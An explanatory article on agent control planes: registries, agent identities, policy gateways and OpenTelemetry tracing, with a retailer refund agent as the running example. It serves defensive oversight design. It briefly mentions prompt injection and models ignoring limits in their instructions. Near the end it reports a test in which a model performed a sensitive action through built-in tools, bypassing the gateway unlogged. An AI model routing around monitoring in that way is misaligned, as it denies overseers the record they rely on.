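# Governance and monitoring tools for multi-agent AI systems

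## What an agent control plane is

An agent control plane is central software that an organisation uses to list its AI agents, record what they do, limit what they may do and judge how well they work. It runs separately from the software that does the agents' work. Vendors began selling products under this name in late 2025, as large companies moved from a few experimental agents towards hundreds, built by different teams on different platforms. *Lack of AI Agent Oversight Brings Dueling Approaches* (Dunlap, 2026), an analyst's note from the research firm GlobalData, says that most organisations lack a clear view of which agents they have, what the agents are for and what they are authorised to do, but it gives no figure. *What is an agent control plane?*, published by IBM, cites the company's own survey, in which 94% of enterprises said that the uncoordinated spread of AI was raising security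 risk and complexity. IBM sells a control plane, so that figure deserves some caution.

### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

An AI model on its own takes in text and produces text. It has no memory between calls and stops after one answer, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. A program called the harness turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The harness sends the model its instructions, the task and a description of the available tools. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments. If it does, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. The loop usually ends when the model replies without a tool call.

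An agent is a model plus a harness. The US standards agency NIST describes agents in much the same way in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as a generative model and software that equips it with tools for "discretionary actions". Engineers disagree about what "harness" covers. Some use it only for the loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding", while others use it for everything except the model. The disagreement hardly matters for oversight, because the model cannot itself move money or change a database under either definition. It can only produce a request that another program has to carry out, which leaves a chance to stop the action before that program runs it.

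Suppose a retailer has a customer service agent. A customer writes that a $430 coffee machine never arrived and asks for a refund. The agent looks up the order, asks the parcel carrier's agent whether the parcel is lost, receives the answer "yes", and calls the retailer's refund tool with the order number and the amount.

The retailer's agent and the carrier's agent already form a multi-agent system, since they exchange messages. The carrier could have offered a plain tracking function that looks up a parcel number and returns its status. Depending on an agent is different, because it can call its own tools and pass the question to other agents before it replies. In many multi-agent systems, a lead agent assigns parts of a job to sub-agents within the same company, which can inspect all of them. Here, the retailer cannot inspect the carrier's agent and sees only the question and the reply.

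### Why nobody can list the actions in advance

In an ordinary refund program, an engineer writes code that pays if the tracking status is "lost" and the amount is below a limit. Anyone who reads the code can trace every path through it. In the agent, the model picks each step after reading everything so far, including the customer's message and the carrier's reply, neither of which the retailer wrote. Models also generally choose words with some randomness, so the same text can lead to different actions.

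Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how different. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times over, which made 1,140 runs. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. One score compared the order of tools between two runs: count the edits that turn one list of tools into the other, divide by the length of the longer list, and subtract from one. If one run of the refund task looks up the order, asks the carrier and pays, while another skips the carrier, that is one edit on a list of three, and the score is 0.67. The average across the benchmark was 0.87. A second score, for how far the arguments of the tool calls matched, averaged 0.69, and it fell to 0.52 on deliberately vague requests. (Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69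 is an artefact, since a step at which two runs call different tools counts as zero agreement on arguments.)

Differences in arguments did not predict failure in this benchmark. Most were harmless, such as a search worded differently or a date in another format. That is less reassuring for refunds, where one of the arguments is the amount of money. The benchmark also tested older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on tasks that usually took only two or three tool calls. Current models may well be more consistent on such short tasks, but companies now give them far longer ones, which give runs more chances to diverge.

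Even if someone could write a complete list of permitted actions, a series of those actions could still do harm, as Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. Suppose the service agent is allowed to read customer records and send messages to the carrier. If it reads a customer's payment details and then sends them to the carrier, it has leaked them through two permitted actions. Ordinary access control would allow both because it judges one request at a time. Tallam is arguing for a particular design, but the problem does not depend on that design.

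### A split borrowed from networking

The word "plane" comes from network engineering. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015), a terminology guide for network researchers, describes a forwarding plane, which many engineers call the data plane, and a control plane. The forwarding plane forwards, drops or changes packets of data according to instructions. The control plane decides where packets should go and sends those decisions to the network's devices. Separating the two lets software program the behaviour of a whole network.

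In an agent system, the data plane consists of the models, harnesses, tools and messages that carry out the work. The control plane holds the list of agents, the rules and the records. These networking terms fit agents imperfectly, for two reasons. First, network engineers had a third category, the management plane, for monitoring, configuring and maintaining devices, and much of what vendors now sell as agent "control" belongs there. Second, and more importantly, a router follows its forwarding table, whereas an agent's model chooses its own next step. The control plane can block that step or shut the agent down, but it does not determine what the model will try.

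A closer precedent is NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture*, a guide to securing networks without trusting any user or device just because it is inside the network. In that design, a policy engine decides whether to grant a request, and an enforcement point in the path of the traffic opens or closes the connection. These components communicate over a control plane, while application data travels on a separate data plane. Designers of agent control planes have borrowed these terms almost unchanged.

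The control plane is kept separate from the agent because a model may not follow a limit written in its instructions. If a retailer writes "never refund more than $500" into the agent's instructions, the model reads that sentence alongside the customer's message and may fail to follow it. The message might even contain a prompt injection, text that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. If every refund has to go through separate software that applies the limit to the tool call, the limit holds whatever the model has read. The research firm Forrester argues in *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* that oversight should sit outside the agent's own loop, so that people can still watch and intervene when the agent behaves unpredictably. Forrester supports this by analogy, for example with JPMorgan, where models are validated by a function independent of the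 teams that build them. The analogy is sensible, but it does not measure how much the separation helps.

Centralising control also creates a new weak point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the control plane the highest-value target in the system, because whoever takes it over controls the authority of every agent. The paper suggests protections such as requiring several people to approve any policy change and keeping a log that nobody can alter.

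### Control planes and orchestration software

Orchestration software determines which agent handles each part of a job, in what order, and what information passes between them. "For a missing parcel, ask the carrier first, then go to the refund step" is an orchestration rule. "This agent may not refund more than $500" is a control rule, and it should hold in whichever workflow the agent is working. A rough test is to imagine switching each one off. The refund request would not reach the next agent without the orchestrator. If only the control plane were off, the agents could still do the job, but nobody would be checking it, unless the retailer has set its enforcement points to block everything when they get no answer.

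Forrester divides the market into three planes, for building agents, orchestrating them and controlling them. Dunlap makes a similar distinction between orchestration frameworks, which are features that coordinate agents, and a control plane, which sits above the agents and applies policy to them wherever they came from.

In practice, the line between a control plane and orchestration is blurry. Forrester's announcement puts orchestration in a separate plane but defines a control plane as software that "inventories, governs, orchestrates, and assures" agents. The newer Forrester definition that Airia (2026), a vendor, quotes in a press release covers "oversight, governance, and controls" but omits orchestration. IBM's control plane also orchestrates. It routes requests, manages the execution of tool calls and handles agents' memory, so a customer's billing question would pass through it on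 the way to the billing agent. A company may reasonably want both in one product, but it then loses some of the independence that was the reason for a separate control plane.

### The refund, followed through the control plane

Two protocols can carry the traffic in the refund example. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for an agent to use tools and data sources, so the retailer can connect its refund tool once and let any compatible agent call it. The AI company Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation now governs it, as Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026) notes.

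Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in 2025, is a standard way for one agent to hand a task to another, including one at a different company. Each A2A agent has an agent card, a file that gives its name, skills, address and login methods.

When the service agent starts on the customer's request, it presents its credential, and the control plane looks it up in the registry, the central list of agents. The agent's entry lists its owner, here the customer service department, and the tools it may use. Because no employee or other agent shares this credential, the retailer can later tell the agent's actions apart from theirs and can withdraw its access without affecting theirs.

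The agent then sends its question to the carrier's agent over A2A, receives the reply that the parcel is lost, and produces a tool call for a $430 refund. The call goes to a gateway, a server that the agent's traffic passes through. The gateway holds the call and requests a decision from the policy engine. Suppose the retailer's policy allows this agent to refund up to $500 once a carrier has confirmed a loss. The engine can read the amount from the call, but the confirmation came in an earlier step, so the engine can check it only if something has recorded that step and supplies the record. If both conditions are met, the engine returns "allow" and the gateway passes the call on. If the model had written 4300 instead of 430, the gateway would have blocked the call.

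Meanwhile, the harness and the gateway send telemetry, which is data about their own activity. The control plane assembles it into a trace, the linked record of all steps for this request. The order lookup, the question to the carrier, the policy decision, and the refund call are each a timed step, called a span. The trace does not include what the carrier's agent did between the question and the answer unless the carrier shares it.

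Finally, software or a person scores the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The same guide describes a test for a refund agent. One part checks the records to confirm that the support ticket is resolved and the refund has gone through. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund within a limit. A second AI model judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. For the coffee machine, the first check is for a single payment of $430 to the right customer.

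The retailer can pass every one of these steps and still refund $430 by mistake. If the carrier's agent was wrong about the parcel, the coffee machine could be in a neighbour's hallway even though the retailer's agent was registered, the refund was permitted, the record on the retailer's side was complete and the score was good.

### Where the term came from, and how vendors stretch it

Engineers used the term "control plane" for networks and cloud systems long before anyone applied it to agents. In an early product use, the code-hosting company GitHub released a preview of what it called an agent control plane on 28 October 2025. *Enterprise AI controls & the agent control plane are in public preview* describes a fairly modest tool, a page where administrators can see the past day's agent sessions, set policies for AI features, and search audit logs that show whether an agent performed an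 action and on which user's behalf. On 18 November, Microsoft announced Agent 365 as "the control plane for AI agents" and made the much broader claim that it also covered agents from other companies' platforms. Forrester published its market definition in December.

In late February 2026, Forrester polled 47 technology vendors, and 79% of those taking part called agent control planes a distinct product category. These vendors would sell the products, so their agreement is weak evidence that the category is coherent. A better sign of demand is that 40% reported customers explicitly asking for a control plane or an equivalent. By July, according to Airia, Forrester was listing 33 vendors in the category.

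They do not all sell the same thing. Fiddler AI's *The Control Plane for AI Agents*, itself a vendor's guide, acknowledges that the phrase no longer means anything specific. Dunlap found in July 2026 that Microsoft's governance features were spread across its own platforms and did not form a distinct layer above everyone's agents, which is hard to reconcile with the November announcement. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, also presents its product as a control plane for many vendors' agents. Ashley (2026), in *Salesforce Stakes Out Multi-Vendor Agent Control Plane*, accepts that the product can discover those agents but says its ability to enforce rules on them is still to be proven. This matters to the retailer because a product that can find an agent on another vendor's platform may be unable to block the refunds that agent issues. Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane* uses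 the opposite label but offers permissions, audit records and a kill switch for agents, which most of its competitors would call a control plane.

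## Registering agents and giving them identities

A retailer can't limit its refund agent until it knows that the agent exists, who is responsible for it and which account it uses. The registry records these facts. Companies already keep lists of staff, laptops and software, and an agent goes through similar stages: somebody finds or announces it, adds it to the list, names an owner, gives it an account and permissions, reviews it from time to time and eventually retires it. Companies lose track of agents more easily than of staff, because an employee can build an agent in an afternoon, change jobs a year later and leave it running.

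### What an entry holds

A complete entry for the refund agent would list its name, purpose, version, network address, platform and owner, the account it uses, the tools and data it can access, and the date of its last review. Commercial registries hold some of this information, and how much they hold depends on how the agent was added.

Agent 365 lists where an agent from another vendor's platform originated, who owns it and which tools it uses (Microsoft, 2026). For an agent on an employee's laptop, it instead lists the device, the user account, the software's version and vendor, and the MCP servers (programs that offer tools through MCP) that the agent can call (Microsoft, *Now generally available*, 2026).

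Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), released its Agent Registry on 31 August. Its automatic entries are sparser. AWS builds the name from an account number, a location and a resource code, then adds the agent's web address and a link back to the running software. The automatic fields don't include an owner. The detection software can't distinguish an agent from a plain tool server in the same hosting service, so it labels both "agent" until someone corrects the entry.

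### How agents get in, and which ones stay out

Many platforms register the agents that developers build on them. Microsoft does this for agents built in Foundry, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder. On other platforms, developers write the entry themselves. In AWS's *Concepts and terminology*, the builder drafts an entry and submits it to a curator, who approves or rejects it. Self-registration misses every agent whose builder used another tool or did not submit an entry. Those agents may well need the most attention, since a builder who skips registration has probably skipped the security review too.

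Syncing copies the list of agents from another platform. In Microsoft's preview of this feature, an administrator gives Agent 365 the login details for an Amazon, Google, Salesforce or Databricks account and presses a button to import that account's agents. Microsoft left scheduled imports for a later release. An agent is missing from Agent 365 if a team built it after the last import or in an account that nobody connected.

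AWS's automatic detection is more current because it adds and removes entries as agents come and go across all of a company's AWS accounts. However, it covers only software on AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents, and that service's gateways. It will not find the retailer's refund agent if the retailer runs that agent on an ordinary rented server.

Scanning looks for agents that employees installed themselves, often without approval, which security teams call shadow AI. Microsoft's security software, Defender, recognises more than 50 agents and MCP servers on Windows and macOS, including the coding assistants Claude Code and Cursor and the personal assistant OpenClaw. It detects them by their activity, and only on devices that the company has enrolled, so it misses agents on a contractor's own laptop. It probably also misses a short script that an employee wrote to call a model directly,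 because the script isn't on any vendor's list of supported agents.

Even with all these methods, a company does not know its total number of agents, so it cannot work out what share it has registered. It can use records that do not depend on registration to estimate how many it has missed. If the retailer's bill from a model provider shows heavy use by a department with no registered agents, someone there is probably running an unregistered one.

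### Who answers for an agent

Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* divides responsibility for an agent between an owner and a sponsor. The owner handles technical administration, while the sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and for decisions such as when to retire it. For the refund agent, the owner might be an engineer and the sponsor the head of customer service.

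These roles have very different powers. Compass Security (2026), a security firm, ran about 460 tests to see which roles and permissions could change agents' accounts in Entra, Microsoft's service for identities and logins. Owners could make every change the firm tried on the template behind an agent's account, including adding new credentials, while sponsors could only add other sponsors. The head of customer service may therefore answer for a refund agent whose settings only the engineer can change, which is reasonable as long as both still work there.

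Microsoft offers workflows that notify managers and reassign the role when a sponsor leaves. Owners can be harder to replace, because administrators can reassign a shared agent only if it was built in Agent Builder or Copilot Studio.

### How an agent's account works

A person usually logs in with a password. An agent identity in Entra has no credential of its own, as Microsoft explains. The credential belongs to a template called a blueprint, from which a company can create many agent identities. When the refund agent needs to reach the refund tool, the login takes three steps:

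1. The software that runs the agent presents the blueprint's credential to Entra and names the agent identity it wants to use.
2. Entra returns an exchange token, a short-lived digital pass tied to that identity.
3. The software trades this for an access token, which carries the agent's own permissions and which the refund tool accepts.

The retailer could create one blueprint for refund agents and a separate identity for each country. The German agent could then be denied access to French orders, and its actions would appear in the logs under its own name. But a thief who stole the blueprint's credential could act as any of the country agents. Compass Security also found that permissions inherited from a blueprint do not appear on the agent's own identity record, so an administrator who checks the French agent's record may underestimate what the agent can do.

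Microsoft bars agents from holding some powerful permissions. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent, and Microsoft's Entra blocked 97 of them. Compass classed six of the other 944 as dangerous.

According to Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM*, Google gives agents a type of account separate from those for people and ordinary programs. These accounts use SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. Each agent gets its own certificate to prove its identity cryptographically, so the agents do not all depend on one template's credential. So far, Google Cloud supports these identities on three of its own services.

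### Acting for a user or on its own account

An agent can act with a particular user's rights (delegated access) or with rights of its own (own access). In the refund example, the customer writes to the retailer and no employee takes part, so the agent needs own access. The retailer can identify the refund agent in the payment log and disable that one account. However, the account must always have enough rights for any refund the agent might have to make, so a prompt injection in one customer's message could make the agent access other customers' orders.

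Now suppose Maria, who works in customer service, reads the complaint herself and asks an AI assistant to issue the refund. With delegated access, the assistant receives a token that carries Maria's rights. If she can refund at most $200, the $430 refund fails, even if the retailer lets its automatic refund agent pay up to $500.

A good log entry for Maria's case names both her and the assistant. If the assistant had used Maria's password, the log would contain only her name, and nobody could tell whether she or the assistant had made the payment. Microsoft has added fields to Entra's audit log that record the type of agent behind an action and the blueprint the agent came from.

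Delegated access also lets the retailer end the assistant's permission to act for Maria or disable the assistant for everyone. When Maria leaves the company, closing her account should end the assistant's access through her. An agent with its own access keeps its rights no matter who leaves, which is convenient for a service that runs day and night but is also how forgotten agents keep their access.

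Vendors have built tools for agents that use a user's delegated access. In September 2026, AWS added a portal where users approve an agent's access to their accounts (*Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). Google can encrypt a user's credential and decrypt it only at the gateway, so the agent never handles it. Google Cloud warns in *AI Agent Authenticator* that giving an assistant its own access can be problematic when it works closely with a user. An assistant with its own access to payroll files, for instance, could show a user salaries that the user is not allowed to look up.

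The two kinds of access are harder to tell apart when an agent keeps working after its user has gone. At a question session in March 2026, a customer asked Microsoft (2026) about this case, and an employee replied that the distinction depends on identity, authorisation and how the agent carries out its actions. That answer leaves the choice to whoever configures the agent. If Maria asks the assistant in the evening to refund everyone whose parcel was on a stolen van, and it uses her token, the log may show her approving 300 refunds while she was asleep.

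Revoking access may also take a little time to work. Microsoft explains that Entra applies its access rules when an agent requests a token. A token the agent already holds may therefore keep working until it expires.

### Review and retirement

In AWS Agent Registry, a curator reviews each submitted entry unless an administrator turns on automatic approval, which applies to all entries or none. Colleagues and other agents can find an entry only after it is approved, but the agent itself can run without approval. An agent that AWS detected automatically may, for example, have been paying refunds for months before a curator reads its entry.

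Reviewing every change is laborious. InfoQ (2026) reported that during the registry's preview, any edit sent an entry back to draft for fresh approval, a nuisance for teams that update their agents often. For automatically detected agents, the released version keeps an approved entry visible when the underlying software changes, until a curator approves the new entry. The catalogue stays usable in the meantime, but colleagues may be relying on an outdated description.

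An agent may no longer be needed some time after it is approved. Microsoft is previewing policies that require agents to be reconfirmed periodically and that detect inactive ones.

To retire the refund agent, the retailer has to remove its entry, shut down the software and withdraw the account. It should keep the records in case a customer disputes a refund months later. When an administrator deletes an agent made in Agent Builder, Microsoft also deletes the agent's files and cannot restore them. Deleting a blueprint deletes every agent identity under it, according to Rencore's *Automation actions for Microsoft Agent 365*, the documentation for a separate governance product. If the retailer's German and French agents share a blueprint, deleting it to retire the German agent would also delete the French agent's identity. It is safer to disable an agent first and delete it later, once it is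 clear that nobody still needs it.

### What Microsoft Agent 365 does, and what is still in preview

Microsoft released Agent 365 on 1 May 2026 and sells it for $15 per user per month or as part of a larger subscription, Microsoft 365 E7. Each licence covers one person who manages or sponsors agents, or who uses them for work, so a retailer with 2,000 such employees would pay $30,000 a month. Microsoft notes that administrators can see the inventory of agents without a licence but need one to apply security and governance controls.

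Microsoft has since added features in stages. Many are previews, which the company does not recommend for live use. The table gives the last announced status of the main features. Its last row comes from Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), a summary of news from the company's November conference.

| Function | Status | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing agents that act with a user's rights | Released | May 2026 |
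| Overseeing agents that work in the background with own access | Released | May 2026 |
| Overseeing agents that join team workflows with own access | Preview | May 2026 |
| Importing agents from Amazon's and Google's platforms | Preview | May 2026 |
| Finding local agents on Windows and macOS | Released | October 2026 |
| Blocking malicious instructions to local agents on Windows | Preview | October 2026 |
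| Entra identities for agents on other vendors' platforms | Preview; rollout due to finish in December | November 2026 |
| Connecting to other platforms without stored keys | Preview | November 2026 |
| Risk assessments of agents on Amazon's, Google's and Anthropic's platforms | Preview | November 2026 |

The finished parts of Agent 365 mostly cover Microsoft's own platforms, employees' computers, and products that partners such as Zendesk have adapted to it. Most of the features that would make it a control plane for agents on rival platforms are still in preview, a year after Microsoft first described it that way.

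By 17 November 2026, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365. The registry is widely used, but the number of agents at work may be lower, because the figure counts registry entries. Microsoft's tools for building agents add them to the registry automatically, whether or not anyone uses them. When a developer publishes a Foundry agent, Microsoft registers the published application separately from the agent, so one agent can produce two entries. Microsoft also defines an agent broadly, as an AI-powered entity that performs tasks "autonomously or semi-autonomously".

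### The AWS and Google registries

AWS and Google built their registries largely so that developers could find and reuse agents. Google Cloud's *Agent Registry overview* lists three goals for its registry, with faster development first and governance last. InfoQ quotes a Southwest Airlines executive who praised the AWS registry for helping teams reuse agents instead of rebuilding them.

| | Microsoft Agent 365 | AWS Agent Registry | Google Agent Registry |
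|---|---|---|---|
| Enters automatically | Agents from Foundry, Copilot Studio and Agent Builder | AgentCore agents and gateways in all of a company's AWS accounts | Agents on supported Google services in one chosen project |
| Other vendors' agents | Imported from connected platforms (preview) | Entered by hand | Entered by hand |
| Main boundary | The platforms and devices a company has connected | One geographic region per automatic registry | One project, the unit into which Google Cloud customers divide their systems |

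These boundaries can cause problems even for a company that uses only one cloud provider. A retailer that runs AgentCore agents in Ireland, Oregon and Tokyo needs three registries with automatic detection, one for each region. Google Cloud's *Register agents* explains that automatic registration does not cover agents in a company's other Google Cloud projects, so someone has to enter those by hand. Google Cloud's security policies refer to agents by the identifiers that the registry generates, so the central gateway cannot find and govern an agent from another project until someone registers it.

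Reuse also depends on good search. InfoQ described a user's very small test of the AWS preview, in which one of three Japanese queries returned no results until the user added descriptions in both languages. In November, AWS added a choice between searching by exact words and searching by meaning, which may help.

### Seeing an agent and being able to stop it

Suppose the refund agent starts paying claims it should refuse, and an administrator notices this in Agent 365. The administrator's options depend on where the agent runs.

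If a developer built the agent in Foundry, Microsoft's own platform, the administrator may first find a "Block" button. This only hides the agent from users of Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft says the agent "remains fully functional" elsewhere, so it would keep paying refunds to customers who reach it through the retailer's website. To stop it, the administrator has to shut down the computing power behind it, which requires separate permissions in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. This works only for a published agent application. If an agent exists only inside a Foundry project, Microsoft lets administrators delete it but not stop it.

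If the agent runs on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI models and agents, the administrator can do only what Amazon's interface and the connected account allow. Microsoft offers actions on imported agents "where supported by the synced platform". The Bedrock permissions Microsoft asks for include one to delete an agent but none to pause it. In May, Microsoft promised that administrators would soon be able to use Agent 365 to start and stop agents on Amazon's and Google's platforms.

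If an outside agent has an Entra identity, the retailer can also revoke that identity to cut the agent off from systems that accept Entra logins. But the agent can keep paying refunds if it reaches the refund tool with an Amazon credential. The parcel carrier's agent belongs to another company, so the retailer can refuse to deal with it but cannot shut it down.

A company choosing a control plane should therefore ask for a demonstration on one of its own agents, in which an administrator presses the button and the company checks whether the next test refund goes through. The result is better evidence than a long list of supported platforms. Blocking individual actions while an agent is running is a separate topic that belongs under enforcement.

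### One central platform, or several

The reasons for keeping all agents in a single registry are mainly practical. Microsoft gives the example of a company whose sales team builds agents in Salesforce, whose data team uses Databricks and whose developers use Amazon Bedrock. Each platform has its own console and records. If an engineer with agents on all three leaves suddenly, someone has to know that all three systems exist and check each one. A single registry makes that job faster and makes agents without an owner easier to spot.

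Centralising also means that a single break-in can do more damage, a danger that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* raised about control planes in general. For example, to import agents from Google through registry sync, which is in preview, the retailer has to give Agent 365 an account that can list, read and delete them. An intruder who gained control of that connection could delete agents on a platform Microsoft does not run. Connections without stored keys, also in preview, would leave the intruder no long-lived key to copy, but they would not help if the intruder had taken over Agent 365 itself, which would still have permission to delete the agents.

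Dependence on a vendor also causes more ordinary problems. In 2026 Microsoft replaced the interface through which customers' software registered agents. In *MC1297981*, a notice to administrators, Microsoft told customers to register the affected agents again before 15 June and to update any automation that used the old interface. The change was only an inconvenience, but customers could not set the timetable. Leaving Microsoft would be harder, because a company whose agents all have Entra identities would have to issue new accounts and rebuild the permissions attached to the old ones.

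Forrester's case for oversight from outside the agent's own loop also applies to vendors, so a company should not depend solely on the platform that runs its agents to enforce limits on them. Forrester described existing agent control planes as largely embedded in individual vendors' ecosystems, and expected the market to take one to two years to settle into products that work across vendors.

Vendors answer that their products already cover other companies' agents, as Microsoft (2025) claimed when it announced Agent 365. The connections to Amazon, Google, Salesforce and others are real progress towards that. But Forrester's argument is about independence as well as coverage, and wider coverage does not make Microsoft independent of the agents it sells. The November release adds to the conflict of interest because it previews a tool that shows customers where their AI spending is paying off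 and makes recommendations. Microsoft would be helping customers judge the value of AI products while selling some of them. There is no evidence that it favours its own products, but customers would find favouritism hard to detect.

Buying from an independent company only partly solves this. Rencore's product can block an unapproved agent on an employee's computer, but it does so through Microsoft's device-management software, Intune, where it creates a rule that copies Agent 365's own block action. An independent company can decide for itself which agents to block, but it needs the platform's interface to block them and can see only what that interface exposes.

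A central list of agents gives the retailer most of the practical benefit even if it can only read from other platforms, and an intruder who took it over would learn a great deal but could not delete anything. The retailer could keep a copy of the list outside the vendor's platform and leave the right to stop or delete agents with the teams that run each platform. In an emergency, phoning the right team would delay the response. For agents that can pay out money, such as the refund agent, a central stop button is probably worth the extra risk if it can stop the agent without deleting it.

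## Recording what agents do

The retailer can stop its refund agent only after someone notices that it is paying the wrong claims. Someone then has to work out which customers it paid, and why. Both jobs need a record that software made while the agent was running. The registry doesn't help because it lists only what the agent may do.

### The refund as a tree of spans

The trace below shows the coffee machine refund as a viewer might display it. The numbers are illustrative, but the layout follows the examples in Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from a database vendor.

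```
START    LENGTH   SPAN
0.00 s   9.40 s   invoke_agent refund-agent
0.02 s   1.30 s   ├── chat            1,200 tokens in, 40 out
1.34 s   0.21 s   ├── execute_tool look_up_order
                  │     arguments: order 58213
                  │     result: coffee machine, $430, parcel 7710
1.57 s   1.42 s   ├── chat            1,390 tokens in, 55 out
3.01 s   3.10 s   ├── invoke_agent carrier-agent
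                  │     arguments: parcel 7710
                  │     result: lost
6.13 s   1.25 s   ├── chat            1,480 tokens in, 48 out
7.40 s   0.62 s   ├── execute_tool issue_refund
                  │     arguments: order 58213, $430
                  │     result: paid, reference R-9024
7.41 s   0.03 s   │   └── policy_check    allow
8.04 s   1.34 s   └── chat            1,560 tokens in, 90 out
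```

Every line with a start time is a span, and an indented span took place within the span above it. A `chat` span records a call to the model, `execute_tool` a tool call, and `invoke_agent` an agent run. These names come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry. The `policy_check` span is the retailer's own addition.

The token counts measure text in words or fragments of words, and are unrelated to the access tokens that agents log in with. The input grows with every call because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model. The four calls total 5,630 input tokens, even though the last one contained only 1,560.

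An engineer can see from this trace that the agent asked the carrier before paying, that the policy engine allowed the payment, and that the agent spent a third of the 9.4 seconds waiting for the carrier. The carrier's span has nothing beneath it because the carrier's agent ran at another company.

### How identifiers join the spans

The harness, the gateway and the refund tool may run on different machines, and each sends its own spans to the control plane. Every span carries the trace's ID, its own ID and the ID of its parent, the span above it in the tree. When the harness calls the gateway, it attaches the trace ID and its current span's ID to the request. The gateway copies the trace ID into its own span and records the harness's span as the parent. The web standard W3C Trace Context sets the format for the IDs in the request.

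The same method works between agents. Suppose the refund agent has to consult a fraud-check agent, built by another team at the retailer, before any refund over $400. If the identifiers arrive, everything the fraud-check agent does appears beneath the refund agent's request. If the request goes through a hand-written tool that drops them, the fraud-check agent starts a new trace:

```
TRACE 4f1a                              TRACE c09e
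invoke_agent refund-agent               invoke_agent fraud-check-agent
├── chat                                ├── chat
├── invoke_agent fraud-check-agent      ├── execute_tool read_history
│     result: approve                   │     result: 6 refunds this month
└── execute_tool issue_refund           └── chat
```

Both agents recorded every step, but nothing connects the six earlier refunds to this payment. An engineer can match the two traces by time if the fraud-check agent handled only one request that minute, but would have to guess if it handled forty. OpenTelemetry's *Zero-code trace-log correlation with OBI* (2026) describes the same problem with ordinary log files, where engineers search by timestamp with no guarantee of a match, and presents a tool that adds the missing identifiers without changes to the application. According to Greptime, traces also used to break between agents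 and MCP servers. OpenTelemetry has since defined how to carry the identifiers across, but this works only if the software on both sides passes them on. Putting the order number in every span is a sensible fallback.

### OpenTelemetry's fields for AI

A control plane that collects spans from several vendors' agents needs those agents to use the same field names. An OpenTelemetry working group has been defining such names for generative AI since April 2024. The table summarises the main fields from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* as of April 2026.

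| Span | Main fields | Fields that are off by default |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model requested, model that answered, input and output tokens, reason the model stopped | Instructions, messages sent to the model, messages it returned |
| Agent run | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier | The same |
| Tool call | Tool's name, type and description; identifier of the call | Arguments, result |

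With the default settings, the trace shows that the agent called the refund tool but omits the amount, so a $430 refund looks the same as a $4,300 one. The tool span also has no field for who authorised the action. A draft standard for agent authorisation from the Internet Engineering Task Force has a similar gap. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) points out that the draft's minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not arguments such as the recipient of an email.

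OpenTelemetry labels each field either stable or "Development", meaning it may still change. In the April versions, only the error type and the server's address and port were stable, and those are general fields that predate the work on AI. In June the project moved the AI conventions to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reported that this repository had no official release by 21 August, and *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) found everything in it still marked "Development" on 4 December.

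The label is a fair warning, because at least one field name has changed. Providers charge different rates for text already processed and stored in a cache, so the conventions count those tokens separately. In May, Greptime listed the field for tokens written to the cache as `cache_creation`, but Holloran's code from December uses `cache_write`. A dashboard that searches for the old name would not find the field in the new spans.

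Companies can also fill the same field with different quantities. Under the convention, the input token count should include cached tokens. Holloran explains that OpenAI's count includes them, but Anthropic's covers only uncached tokens. Suppose 1,480 of the 1,560 input tokens in the refund's last model call came from the cache. OpenAI would report 1,560, while Anthropic would report 80 and put the rest in separate fields. If the retailer copies both numbers into one cost chart, the Anthropic model will look much cheaper than it is.

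Vendors have adopted the format anyway. In October 2026, Anthropic began a public beta that exports traces from its platform through OpenTelemetry (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*).

### Where to make the record

Companies can record an agent's actions inside the harness, at a gateway or in the operating system of the machine it runs on.

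| Place | What the record contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The model's input and output, each tool call the harness runs, token counts, the order of steps | Steps the harness's developers did not set it to record |
| Gateway | Each call that passes through, with its arguments, the caller's identity and the policy decision | Calls that take another route, and steps inside the agent |
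| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections and, with some tools, the text sent to and from the model | The business meaning of an action, and anything on another company's machines |

The harness provides the most complete record of a single run, but someone has to add the recording code to each agent framework and maintain it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes "substantial engineering time" per framework, so the project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of the work.

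A gateway record is easier to standardise, because the gateway receives calls from every agent in the same form. But it misses any action an agent takes without calling the gateway. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway with two agent harnesses and left their built-in tools for files, commands and web access switched on. The model performed the sensitive action with those tools and never called the gateway, so the gateway logged nothing.

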